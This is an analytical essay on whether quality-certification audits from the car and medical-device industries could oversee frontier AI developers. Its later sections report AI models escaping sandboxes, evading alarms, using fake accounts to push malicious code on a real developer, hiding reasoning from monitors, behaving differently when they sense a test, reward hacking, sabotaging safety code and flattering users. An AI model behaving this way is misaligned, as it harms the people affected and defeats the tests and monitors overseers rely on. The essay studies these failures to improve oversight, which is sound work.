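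Plants that certified early complied significantly better than their matched controls, while plants that certified late had a smaller advantage. One plausible explanation is that the early plants wanted a better system, while many of the later ones wanted to keep a customer. Gray and colleagues also found that compliance deteriorated in the years after certification. ISO 9000 certificates come with regular surveillance audits, but these evidently did not prevent the decline. This gives reason to doubt that a yearly audit will keep an AI developer at the standard it reached in its first year.

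The largest set of product data offers little evidence that certified suppliers make better products. *ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment* (Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2012) examined 46,541 deliveries from 791 suppliers to an American military shipbuilder between January 2008 and May 2010. The shipbuilder inspected each delivery and its paperwork. Suppliers whose quality systems met ISO 9001 had more deliveries rejected than the others.

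| Deliveries compared | Number | Rejected, ISO 9001 suppliers | Rejected, other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46,541 | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| All, ignoring faults in paperwork | 46,541 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| From manufacturers | 30,429 | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| From distributors | 16,112 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Part numbers that both groups supplied | 5,794 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. When both groups supplied the same part numbers, the difference disappeared, which suggests that the ISO 9001 suppliers had been making parts that were harder to get right. Results also varied widely between types of goods, with ISO 9001 suppliers doing worse on valves and better on lighting.

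These figures don't prove that ISO 9001 is useless. Blessner and colleagues counted a supplier as conforming if its system met the standard, even if no certification body had audited it. Some of the other suppliers may have followed another quality system, and military contracts impose demanding requirements on all suppliers. The statistical tests also treat each delivery as independent, although one careless supplier could account for hundreds of rejections. Still, if ISO 9001 systems greatly reduced defects, the effect should be visible when firms with and without them supply the same valve.

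Some firms hold a certificate without really following the standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes a study by Aravind and Christmann (2011) of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management. Certified facilities as a whole did no better than uncertified ones, though those that implemented the standard well did. Firms that had put little time or money into their environmental systems performed no differently from firms that had not adopted the standard.

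This finding helps explain the mixed results elsewhere, because an average over all certified firms combines those that changed how they work with those that wrote a manual and didn't use it. It also suggests that an auditor of AI developers should focus on whether they follow their safety frameworks. Two companies could publish nearly identical frameworks, and only one might delay a release when an evaluation goes badly.

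### Whether an inspector's findings predict recalls

The best evidence for Premise 1 is about prediction and also comes from medical devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared the results of FDA plant inspections over seven years with later product recalls. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different factors raise or lower the chance of an event at each moment if it has not yet happened. Their version allowed for plants with more than one recall.

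Inspection results reliably predicted recalls, so they reflected real conditions at the plants. Recalls are also a better test than the number of violations an inspector records, which can fall because the plant has improved or because the inspector is looking less hard. George Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are more objective because they are "hard to manipulate". However, companies start many recalls themselves, so a conscientious firm might recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

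An FDA inspector's findings were highly predictive of medical device recalls on a first visit to a plant and much less so on later ones, George Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose when the same inspector kept coming back, whatever the inspection result. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the risk was 57 percent higher after an inspector's third audit of a firm.

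That last figure, the most dramatic, is based on much less data than the others. The study's online appendix counts 4,767 inspections, of which 3,197 were an inspector's first visit to the site, 1,285 were a second, and only 285, or 6 percent, were third or later visits. The researchers suspect that inspectors become complacent and that plants relax when they see a familiar face, so they recommend rotating inspectors.

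The two studies of medical devices make a reasonable case for part of Premise 1. Certified plants, at least the early ones, followed their processes better, and inspectors' findings about plants predicted recalls. But neither study shows that a certification audit predicts recalls. FDA inspectors work for the government, while a plant pays its own certification body, and experiments elsewhere suggest that who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

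Nobody could repeat this research on frontier AI developers any time soon. If ten developers were each audited once a year, collecting 4,767 inspections would take more than four centuries. The AI industry also has no settled equivalent of a recall that researchers could count. Anyone who designs an audit for AI developers will have to rely on evidence from other industries and look closely at individual failures.

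### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata was one of the world's largest makers of vehicle safety equipment. Its airbags used an inflator, a metal canister in which a chemical propellant burns very fast to fill the bag with gas. According to a document from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the propellant contained ammonium nitrate. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant could burn too fast and blow the canister apart, sending metal fragments into the driver or passengers.

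The first known inflator rupture happened in Switzerland in 2003, according to Aerossurance's *Airbag Explosions*. By early 2016 investigators had linked the inflators to ten deaths and 139 injuries. The Vindicator's *Takata panel finds problems with its air bag quality processes* reported a recall of about 50 million vehicles worldwide at that point, and the recall later grew much larger.

Takata supplied both Ford and General Motors, which required QS-9000 certificates of their direct suppliers from the late 1990s and later moved to ISO/TS 16949. Takata's plants were therefore presumably certified while they were making the faulty inflators. It is less clear which certificate covered each inflator plant and what its auditors found, so the case isn't evidence that a particular audit was badly done. It does show that a supplier can make dangerous parts even when its customers require certification.

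Under either standard, an auditor had to check that the company had working processes for designing products, testing them, keeping records and correcting faults. The auditor did not have to repeat the tests or set off any inflators. If someone inside the company altered a test report, the auditor could find it properly signed and filed and not notice the change.

Some people at Takata knew of problems with the data. The US Senate Commerce Committee describes a 2005 memorandum in which Bob Schubert, an airbag engineer, raised serious concerns with a vice president about the manipulation of test data for one inflator. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in an American court over false test data it had given to carmakers. Part approval therefore failed too, because carmakers approve a part largely on data that the supplier sends them. Certification and part approval both relied on Takata's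 records, so they were less independent than they looked.

Even honest data might not have been enough, because a new inflator could pass its tests and become dangerous a decade later in a humid climate. Takata commissioned an independent panel, led by former US transportation secretary Samuel Skinner, which recommended that the company's standards try to account for how long cars now stay on the road and how much climates differ.

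The panel also found faults that a good system audit might have caught. Takata could move a design into production while questions about it remained open, and nobody had clear ownership of a product, according to IndustryWeek's *Takata Told to Improve Quality Culture* (2016). An auditor doesn't need to understand propellant chemistry to ask who is responsible for an inflator, or why the factory is making one when the engineers still have questions. Nor does an auditor need to be an expert in machine learning to ask an AI developer who can stop a release and which evaluation results were still missing when the last model was released.

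### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. The case is useful here because courts have examined in detail what PIP's auditor had to do, although the company was not in the car industry.

European law required breast implant manufacturers to have their quality systems assessed by a *notified body*, a private company that a government authorises to check products before sale. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV NORD. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and, after the rules for implants became stricter, also examined the design file. It did not have to test implants from the production line, so the certificate depended on PIP making the product described in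 its file.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French government inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The German courts rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court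 held TÜV Rheinland negligent towards other women.

Even if TÜV Rheinland did everything the rules required, those rules made it hard to catch a manufacturer that lied. The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of products or of material from the production process.

PIP's auditor needed to check whether the factory was making the approved design. An auditor of an AI developer would have a similar job, because a favourable evaluation report is of little use if the developer tested one set of weights and released another. Checking that the weights match is much easier than judging whether the model is safe, but an auditor can't do it by reading documents alone.

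### Whether a floor is enough

Defenders of certification reply that it was never meant to guarantee good products, so these cases don't show that it failed. Niall Kealey, who helps oversee the IATF scheme at Britain's motor industry association, calls certification "a bit like a passport into the sector" in CQI's *Standards and nonconformity in the automotive sector*. Bureau Veritas' *IATF 16949* describes the standard as a minimum requirement for suppliers. ISO and IAF also disclaim any guarantee of products. On this view, the audit keeps out plants that don't calibrate their gauges or investigate complaints, and part approval checks the parts themselves.

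Trellis, which covers sustainable business, makes the same concession about ISO 14001 but adds that certification "is not a bad step", given how much work it takes to set up such a system.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that Takata and PIP alone prove audits worthless. We can't tell from two scandals how many bad plants audits turned away or improved, and no check catches every fraud. But defenders of audits should apply the same standard to good results. If a certifier cites a low rate of poor performers as proof that its audits work, it can't also say that the certificate was never about products when a certified company's products kill people.

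To work as a minimum standard, certification must also exclude some suppliers. To show that it does, the scheme's owners could publish how often plants fail their first certification audit, and how parts from plants that barely passed compare with parts from other certified plants. Carmakers already have the delivery and defect figures, and certification bodies have the audit findings. Matching the two would directly test whether audit results predict supplier performance in the industry where the scheme began, without needing uncertified plants for comparison.

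For an AI developer, a minimum standard might require the company to run the evaluations it promised, keep the original results, and report any bad results to the people who decide on releases. Auditors could check all of this without predicting how a model will behave, if they could see the original records and talk to the staff who ran the tests. A developer could meet all these requirements and still release a dangerous model, because its evaluations missed the danger or its framework allowed the release anyway.

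## Why a new training run is not another part from the same line

An auditor spends only a few days a year at the caliper plant, but the plant makes parts all year. Carmakers accept this because June's calipers come off the same line as March's. Under premise 2, what an auditor learned about an AI developer in March would likewise still be good evidence about a model the developer trained in June. We can judge this premise better if we know how a factory can make confident claims about parts that nobody has measured.

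### Process capability

Take a line that grinds steel shafts. The drawing asks for a diameter of 10.00 mm with a tolerance of 0.05 mm either way, so any shaft between 9.95 and 10.05 mm is acceptable. The plant measures 100 shafts and finds a mean of 10.01 mm and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a shaft from the mean) of 0.008 mm. Engineers summarise this with an index of *process capability* called Cpk, which is the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations:

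Cpk = (10.05 − 10.01) / (3 × 0.008) = 0.04 / 0.024 ≈ 1.67

Carmakers commonly ask for 1.33 or 1.67, so this line is doing well. The nearer limit is five standard deviations from the mean. If the diameters follow a normal distribution, about one shaft in 3.5 million will be too thick, and far fewer will be too thin. The plant has used 100 measurements to draw a conclusion about millions of shafts, most of which it hasn't made yet.

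That conclusion depends on a stable process and a large enough sample. If the grinding wheel wears and the mean rises to 10.03 mm, Cpk drops to 0.83 and about one shaft in 160 is too thick. With a sample of 100 shafts, a measured Cpk of 1.67 is compatible with a true value between about 1.4 and 1.9. With ten shafts, the range is roughly 0.9 to 2.5. With a single shaft, Cpk can't be calculated because there is no standard deviation.

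So the plant can reason from the shafts it has measured to the ones it hasn't only if it has:

- a stable process, in which the machine, material and method stay the same or change in ways the plant notices;
- many units from that process;
- a property it can measure, with a gauge that gives the same answer each time;
- an agreed limit, so that everyone knows which shafts are bad.

Much of what an automotive auditor checks, from calibration stickers to records of tool changes, helps keep the process stable and the measurements reliable, so an audit in March is still some evidence about the parts made in June.

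### One run makes one model

A training run produces one set of weights. The developer may then run the model on thousands of computers, but the copies are identical, so a fault in the weights is in every copy, and inspecting more copies adds no information. No customer gets a bad copy of a good model, however, and if the weights have stayed on the developer's own computers, the developer can replace every copy in about a day. Carmakers, by contrast, had to recall tens of millions of vehicles to replace Takata's inflators.

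To measure how much its training process varies, a developer would have to repeat a run with the same recipe and compare the resulting models. It could afford to do this with a short fine-tuning run, and the results would be useful, but it is unlikely to repeat its largest and most expensive run for this purpose. Developers usually start a new run to change something, such as the training data or the way they score the model's answers.

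These changes come quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the model's first year. The updates concerned personality and helpfulness, and each involved new training. OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. Anthropic published its safety test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. (Mythos is the version of Anthropic's most capable model with looser safeguards, which the company offers mainly to vetted users.) A plant that changed its methods this often would have no stable process from which to calculate a Cpk.

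Even a single release can involve several sets of weights. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and in a later report it calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Any training Anthropic did after METR received that version would have produced weights METR had not tested.

### What to measure, and how much is too much

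A model can respond differently each time it is given the same task, so two testers may get different results where two people measuring a shaft with good gauges would agree. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes it using fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of nine in 43, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about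 an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The answer also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that puts a model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers weaken the sandbox on purpose and leave something outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models did. Counting every exit therefore gives a much worse figure than counting only what the model did afterwards. Unlike a shaft's diameter, the result can also change with the instructions supplied. Simple measures that leave the weights alone, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the number of exits by as much as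 96 percent.

Many safety properties also lack an agreed limit. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of specialists worked on difficult biological problems with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that someone without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 8.4 days.

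Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, agrees, but wants to know what number would have put the model above it. Without that number, nobody can tell how far below the threshold the model is. Similarly, a plant might measure its shafts to a hundredth of a millimetre but have no drawing that specifies the permitted diameter.

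A developer or a regulator could fix this by choosing a number. For some properties, even a fairly arbitrary number would be an improvement, as long as they chose it before seeing the results.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

A developer can also do without an index and simply count failures. Suppose it runs 10,000 tests for some dangerous behaviour and sees none. If the model fails at a true rate *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of 10,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sheet 5 percent of the time solves

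(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03 percent. (For any large number of clean tests *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.)

Even a rate of 0.03 percent means 30,000 cases in 100 million uses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had only one conversation, the same rate would produce 150,000 cases a week.

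This is only an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower, or zero. But to be equally confident that the behaviour occurs no more than once in 100 million uses, the developer would need to run about 300 million tests without seeing it.

Only 100 measurements on the shaft line gave a much stronger result because each one showed how far the shaft was from the limit. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester usually learns only that it refused, not how close it came to helping. Tests that measure that margin would be very valuable. One might record how many attempts an expert needs before the model helps.

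The calculation also works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording makes no difference. The developer then has only 100 independent results, and the bound is about 3 percent. Some users will also look for failures by trying one wording after another. If they post a successful wording online, the old failure rate will be a poor predictor of how often the system fails.

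### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For these reasons, behaviour might shift between runs without anyone noticing, and OpenAI has described a case in which it did. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

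OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked helpful alone may have done harm together. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up. People can be too fond of agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, which OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

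An auditor who visited in March 2025 could have found a documented release process that people followed, but in April the developer released a worse model under the same process.

### When a small change has wide effects

OpenAI could at least see afterwards how a reward for popular answers might lead to flattery. Other research has produced changes that are much harder to anticipate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave harmful advice or endorsed ideas such as AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026.

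The effect depended on the context of the user's request, which an engineer might easily have thought unimportant. Training on equally insecure code did not make the model broadly misbehave when the user in the examples had asked for that code for a computer security class.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar result in conditions closer to a developer's real work. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Adding a few words to the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour,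 although the model still cheated.

The researchers in both studies were looking for problems, and a developer would probably notice a model that favoured enslaving humans. The finding is more worrying because it makes it harder to choose which tests to run. A developer that changes how its model learns to write code can't safely limit its tests to code. Engineers at a plant that fits a new grinding wheel have an easier choice, because they know to check the diameter and finish of the shafts and needn't worry that the steel has changed.

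### From 39 percent to 3.1 percent

Behaviour can also improve. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

The two models have the same maker and nearly the same name, but a test of the first would have given a badly wrong idea of the second. The difference in their scores may still be the result of a good process. If the developer measured a problem, changed its training and measured again, the difference is the size of the correction. An automotive auditor would be pleased to see a plant do this. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent on the same test, which suggests that Anthropic had found a method it could apply to more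 than one model and hadn't just been lucky with one run.

The improvement was uneven. Mythos 5.1 came between the two, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its results on the standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", explaining that the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

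AISI also found that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at getting out of a sandbox unnoticed when testers told it to try. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, gives the figures for the most weakly protected sandbox, where 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of all its test episodes, and AISI was testing a version without the usual safeguards. Together, the two tests suggest that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined than earlier models to leave its sandbox but more able to, which means either test alone would be misleading about the direction of change.

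### Models that recognise a test

A model may also get a good result because it detected that it was being tested. A steel shaft can't behave better while someone is measuring it, but some cars could. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel vehicles with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Engineers had to write that software, whereas a language model may detect a test from clues in the task without anyone having intended it.

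AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses this problem. In 96 percent of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic has tried to measure whether behaviour changes by using tools that interpret a model's internal activity, then having a judge model score each transcript for whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share of transcripts scored as showing this was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5,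 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because a model that becomes more careful in a test makes the developer overconfident, while one that treats the test as a harmless game looks worse than it is.

Mythos 5 may have been doing the latter during AISI's hacking exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning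 mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. After the incident, newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent. It also undermines the calculation with 10,000 clean tests, because a model that recognises all 10,000 as tests gives us little evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

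### What stays the same from run to run

A supporter of certification could accept all of this and still reject the comparison with shafts, because a system audit examines a developer's people, tests and decisions, which don't change with every training run. Mostly the same people train the March and June models. They use many of the same tests, and the same managers decide whether to release each model. O’Rahilly and Kaviani, for instance, write that Anthropic now runs their sandbox test on new Claude models before deployment. An auditor could check that this happens and what result would delay a release.

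Brundage and colleagues divide the work similarly. Auditors would periodically make deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and carry out separate reviews for major releases and serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes from day to day. Each finding would come with the assumptions behind it, and would lapse when one of them no longer held.

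The GPT-4o episode is a good test of how much an audit of these slower things could achieve. OpenAI's response was respectable by automotive standards. It contained the problem by changing the model's instructions, corrected it by restoring the old version, and published an early analysis of the cause a week after the update. It then announced changes to the system that would make sycophancy tests part of the release process and allow problems such as deception or unreliability to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the user figures looked good. In the car industry, an auditor would have returned within 90 days of recording a major nonconformity to check whether such changes were working.

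A careful auditor might have found the weakness beforehand. Automotive auditors check that a plant has a way to measure each critical dimension on the drawing. An auditor at OpenAI could similarly have checked which test covered each kind of behaviour that the Model Spec discouraged. In March 2025, researchers were studying issues related to sycophancy, but no release test covered it.

That gap is easier to see now than it would have been then. The Model Spec covers many behaviours, and an auditor might have found thirty gaps without knowing which would cause trouble in April. Even so, the list would have been useful, and it might have led the developer to take the expert testers' unease more seriously.

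Test methods for AI models also stay reliable for less time than a gauge does. Developers and testers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, which works less well if the model can do more without writing. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them show their working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both acknowledge that some of their recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. An auditor who approved a monitoring method in March would need to check in June whether it still worked, even if the company had not changed it.

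Premise 2 therefore holds only as a claim about the developer. A good audit in March gives some reason to expect that the company will test the June model properly, keep the results and let someone stop the release, but very little reason to expect any particular result from those tests. This rules out relying on the certificate alone, but not a scheme that also tests each new model. The car industry and medical regulators already have rules about which product changes require a new check.

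An auditor also can't expect to learn quickly from a developer's record whether its release process works. Suppose a company makes five major releases in a year and none causes serious trouble. If we treat each release as an independent trial of the process, the earlier formula, with five in place of 10,000, gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate. With so few releases, the auditor will learn more by finding out how people made each decision, starting with the ones where somebody objected.

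## What has to be approved again when the product changes

A certified plant still needs its customer's approval for every new caliper, and may need it again if it later changes the alloy, the mould or the site. So carmakers do not accept premise 3, that a certificate makes product-by-product checks unnecessary. The rules on re-approval may be the most useful thing an AI regulator could take from the car industry, because a frontier developer changes its product constantly and somebody has to decide which changes need a new approval.

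### From the sample run to the signed warrant

Most part approval follows *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) 4th edition* (2006), a manual from AIAG, an American automotive trade association. The manual's purpose is to find out whether the supplier understands the customer's requirements and whether the supplier's process could meet them consistently in a real production run at the promised speed.

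Parts makers impose the same procedure on their own suppliers. The *Supplier PPAP Handbook* (2018) from Prestolite, which makes alternators and starter motors, explains it step by step.

The supplier begins with a sample production run of at least 300 consecutive parts. The run has to use the same equipment, tools, workers and speed as normal production, so a batch that an engineer made by hand would not count. If a mould has four cavities, the supplier measures parts from all four, since any one of them may be worn. Some customers also run their own trials, for which Astemo's *Supplier Development* (2026), another parts maker's manual, normally specifies 300 parts.

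Ford splits the run into phases. Huf, a maker of car locks, passes Ford's rules on to its own suppliers in *Customer Specific Requirements* (2025). The document describes an early run at full speed, a check of the parts from at least one production line, and then a check of every line and of total capacity. For the initial study of process capability, the supplier takes at least 125 measurements, covering all shifts and tools.

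The supplier then assembles an evidence file with up to 18 items, including:

- a copy of the customer's drawing with a number beside every dimension and note, so that a reader can match each one to a measurement;
- an analysis of how the process could fail, how serious each failure would be, and how likely the plant is to catch it;
- a control plan, which lists what the plant will check during production, and how;
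- results of measurements and material tests, with proof that the laboratory was qualified to do them;
- a study of the gauges themselves.

For the gauge study, Ford's rules call for at least three people to measure ten parts three times each. The gauge is unacceptable if the combined error from the gauge and the people using it exceeds 30 percent of the tolerance. Similarly, three teams could run the same AI evaluation on the same model and report how far their results differed before anyone relied on the score.

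The last item is the *part submission warrant*, a form that summarises the file and that the customer signs to accept the part. Gore, which makes vents for car parts, may not ship to a customer that needs a PPAP until the customer has returned the signed warrant, according to its *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview*. Prestolite either approves or rejects a submission and never gives interim approval. Ford allows interim approval under rules it revised in 2024, according to IATF.

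Prestolite examines some parts more closely than others, using five submission levels. It may want only the warrant for a simple catalogue part, but it normally wants samples and the complete data for a new one. It can also review everything at the supplier's factory. It expects the supplier to have the full evidence at every level, because it may ask for that evidence later.

The 300-part requirement would need adapting for AI, because the parts are used to measure how much one differs from the next, and copies of a model are identical. The rule about using production tools and workers has a clear equivalent in testing the exact weights that users will get, with the same instructions, filters and tools. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 would not meet that standard, because they came from an early version almost seven weeks before release.

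### What the customer hears and what the certifier hears

Prestolite's suppliers must get its consent before they change a part or the process that makes it. Prestolite then decides whether the change needs a new submission. Its list of possible reasons for one includes restarting a tool that has been idle for a year and changing how the plant inspects parts. Ford's list, as Huf gives it, adds any change in the supplier's operating pattern. Ford also wants a small requalification every twelve months, with full measurements of at least five parts, even if nothing has changed.

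The certification body TÜV NORD instead requires a plant to report changes that could affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. Most of the examples it gives are changes to the company. It may respond with a *special audit*, an extra visit outside the yearly cycle. Failing to report such a change is a material breach of contract, and the plant can lose its certificate as a result.

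| Change at the plant | On Prestolite's list for part approval? | On TÜV NORD's list for certification? |
|---|---|---|
| New source of raw material | Yes | No |
| New or modified tool | Yes | No |
| Tool restarted after 12 idle months | Yes | No |
| New inspection method | Yes | No |
| Production moved to another site | Yes | Yes |
| New owner | No | Yes |
| New top management | No | Yes |
| Part of the quality system outsourced | No | Yes |

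Neither list is exhaustive, but they overlap surprisingly little. A plant could change its alloy, moulds and inspection method, and its certification body might not hear of any of these changes until the next yearly audit. That is reasonable as long as the customer is checking the parts. An AI regulator that copied only the certification rules might not be told about a developer's new model, even though it would be told about a new chief executive.

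The two halves do share some information. If a carmaker puts a plant on special status because of bad parts, the plant may have to tell its certification body. A scheme for AI developers should copy this, because an auditor who hears that a model failed a test before release, or caused harm afterwards, has a good reason to visit early.

### Adding software to the rules

Car parts increasingly contain software, which a supplier can change without changing a mould. Ford addressed this in June 2026 by adding an appendix, "Software Industrialization Requirements", to its part-approval rules. Industrialisation here means taking a design from the engineers into regular production. The same revision updates references to Ford's engineering alerts to include deviations in Jira, a program that software teams use to track tasks and faults.

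Since the end of January 2025, General Motors has required suppliers to upload a yearly assessment of software assurance, where it applies to them, as part of its requirements for IATF 16949, the automotive quality management system standard.

The second edition of the standard will go further. According to IATF France, its drafters want suppliers to apply existing quality principles throughout the life of embedded software, without adding needless complexity. Although the industry has been certifying plants for a quarter of a century, the drafters still consider the launch of a new product or process one of its riskiest phases. They want a more structured approach to launches and to managing changes.

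### How carmakers get permission to update a car

Governments had to deal with software changes before the certification scheme did, because carmakers can now send updates to cars already on the road. In much of the world, a carmaker needs *type approval*, a government authority's permission to sell a particular type of vehicle. An authority that approves a car's steering in March needs to know whether the steering still complies after an update in June.

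Two UN regulations that came into force in 2021 address this. They bind only the countries that apply them, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Each sets requirements for the carmaker's management system as well as for the vehicle.

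According to *Software updates*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, a carmaker under Regulation 156 sets up a software update management system, which the authority or a testing company it designates audits. If the carmaker passes, it gets a certificate valid for at most three years, and the authority keeps checking during that time. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity publisher, adds that the authority can withdraw the vehicle's type approval if the carmaker stops complying.

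In an English copy of Regulation 156 on Glama, the certificate is one item in the carmaker's application for type approval and does not itself approve a car. The carmaker must also submit a representative vehicle for testing. The authority must keep its file on the vehicle available for at least ten years after the last such vehicle leaves the production line, according to the legal database Lexploria.

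After approval, the carmaker checks whether each update affects anything the authority approved. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, gives the example of an update that affects compliance with the UN rules on steering. The carmaker has to get an extension of its steering approval, and the steering software's identification number changes from 0023 to 0024. An update that only rearranges the radio menu would need no extension.

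The identification number, called an RXSWIN, stands for the software configuration that the approval depends on. itemis, a company that sells compliance software, explains that a carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to a given number. The rules cover updates made in a workshop or over the air, but over-the-air updates must meet extra requirements, such as not leaving the car unusable if they fail.

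The argument for certifying developers faces a difficulty because the developer would be the first to judge whether a change was big enough to report. This arrangement helps with that. Carmakers also judge their own updates, but the authority has audited how they do it and can check the record left by the identification numbers. The audit makes it reasonable to leave small changes to the company. Premise 3 gives the audit a larger role, which is less believable.

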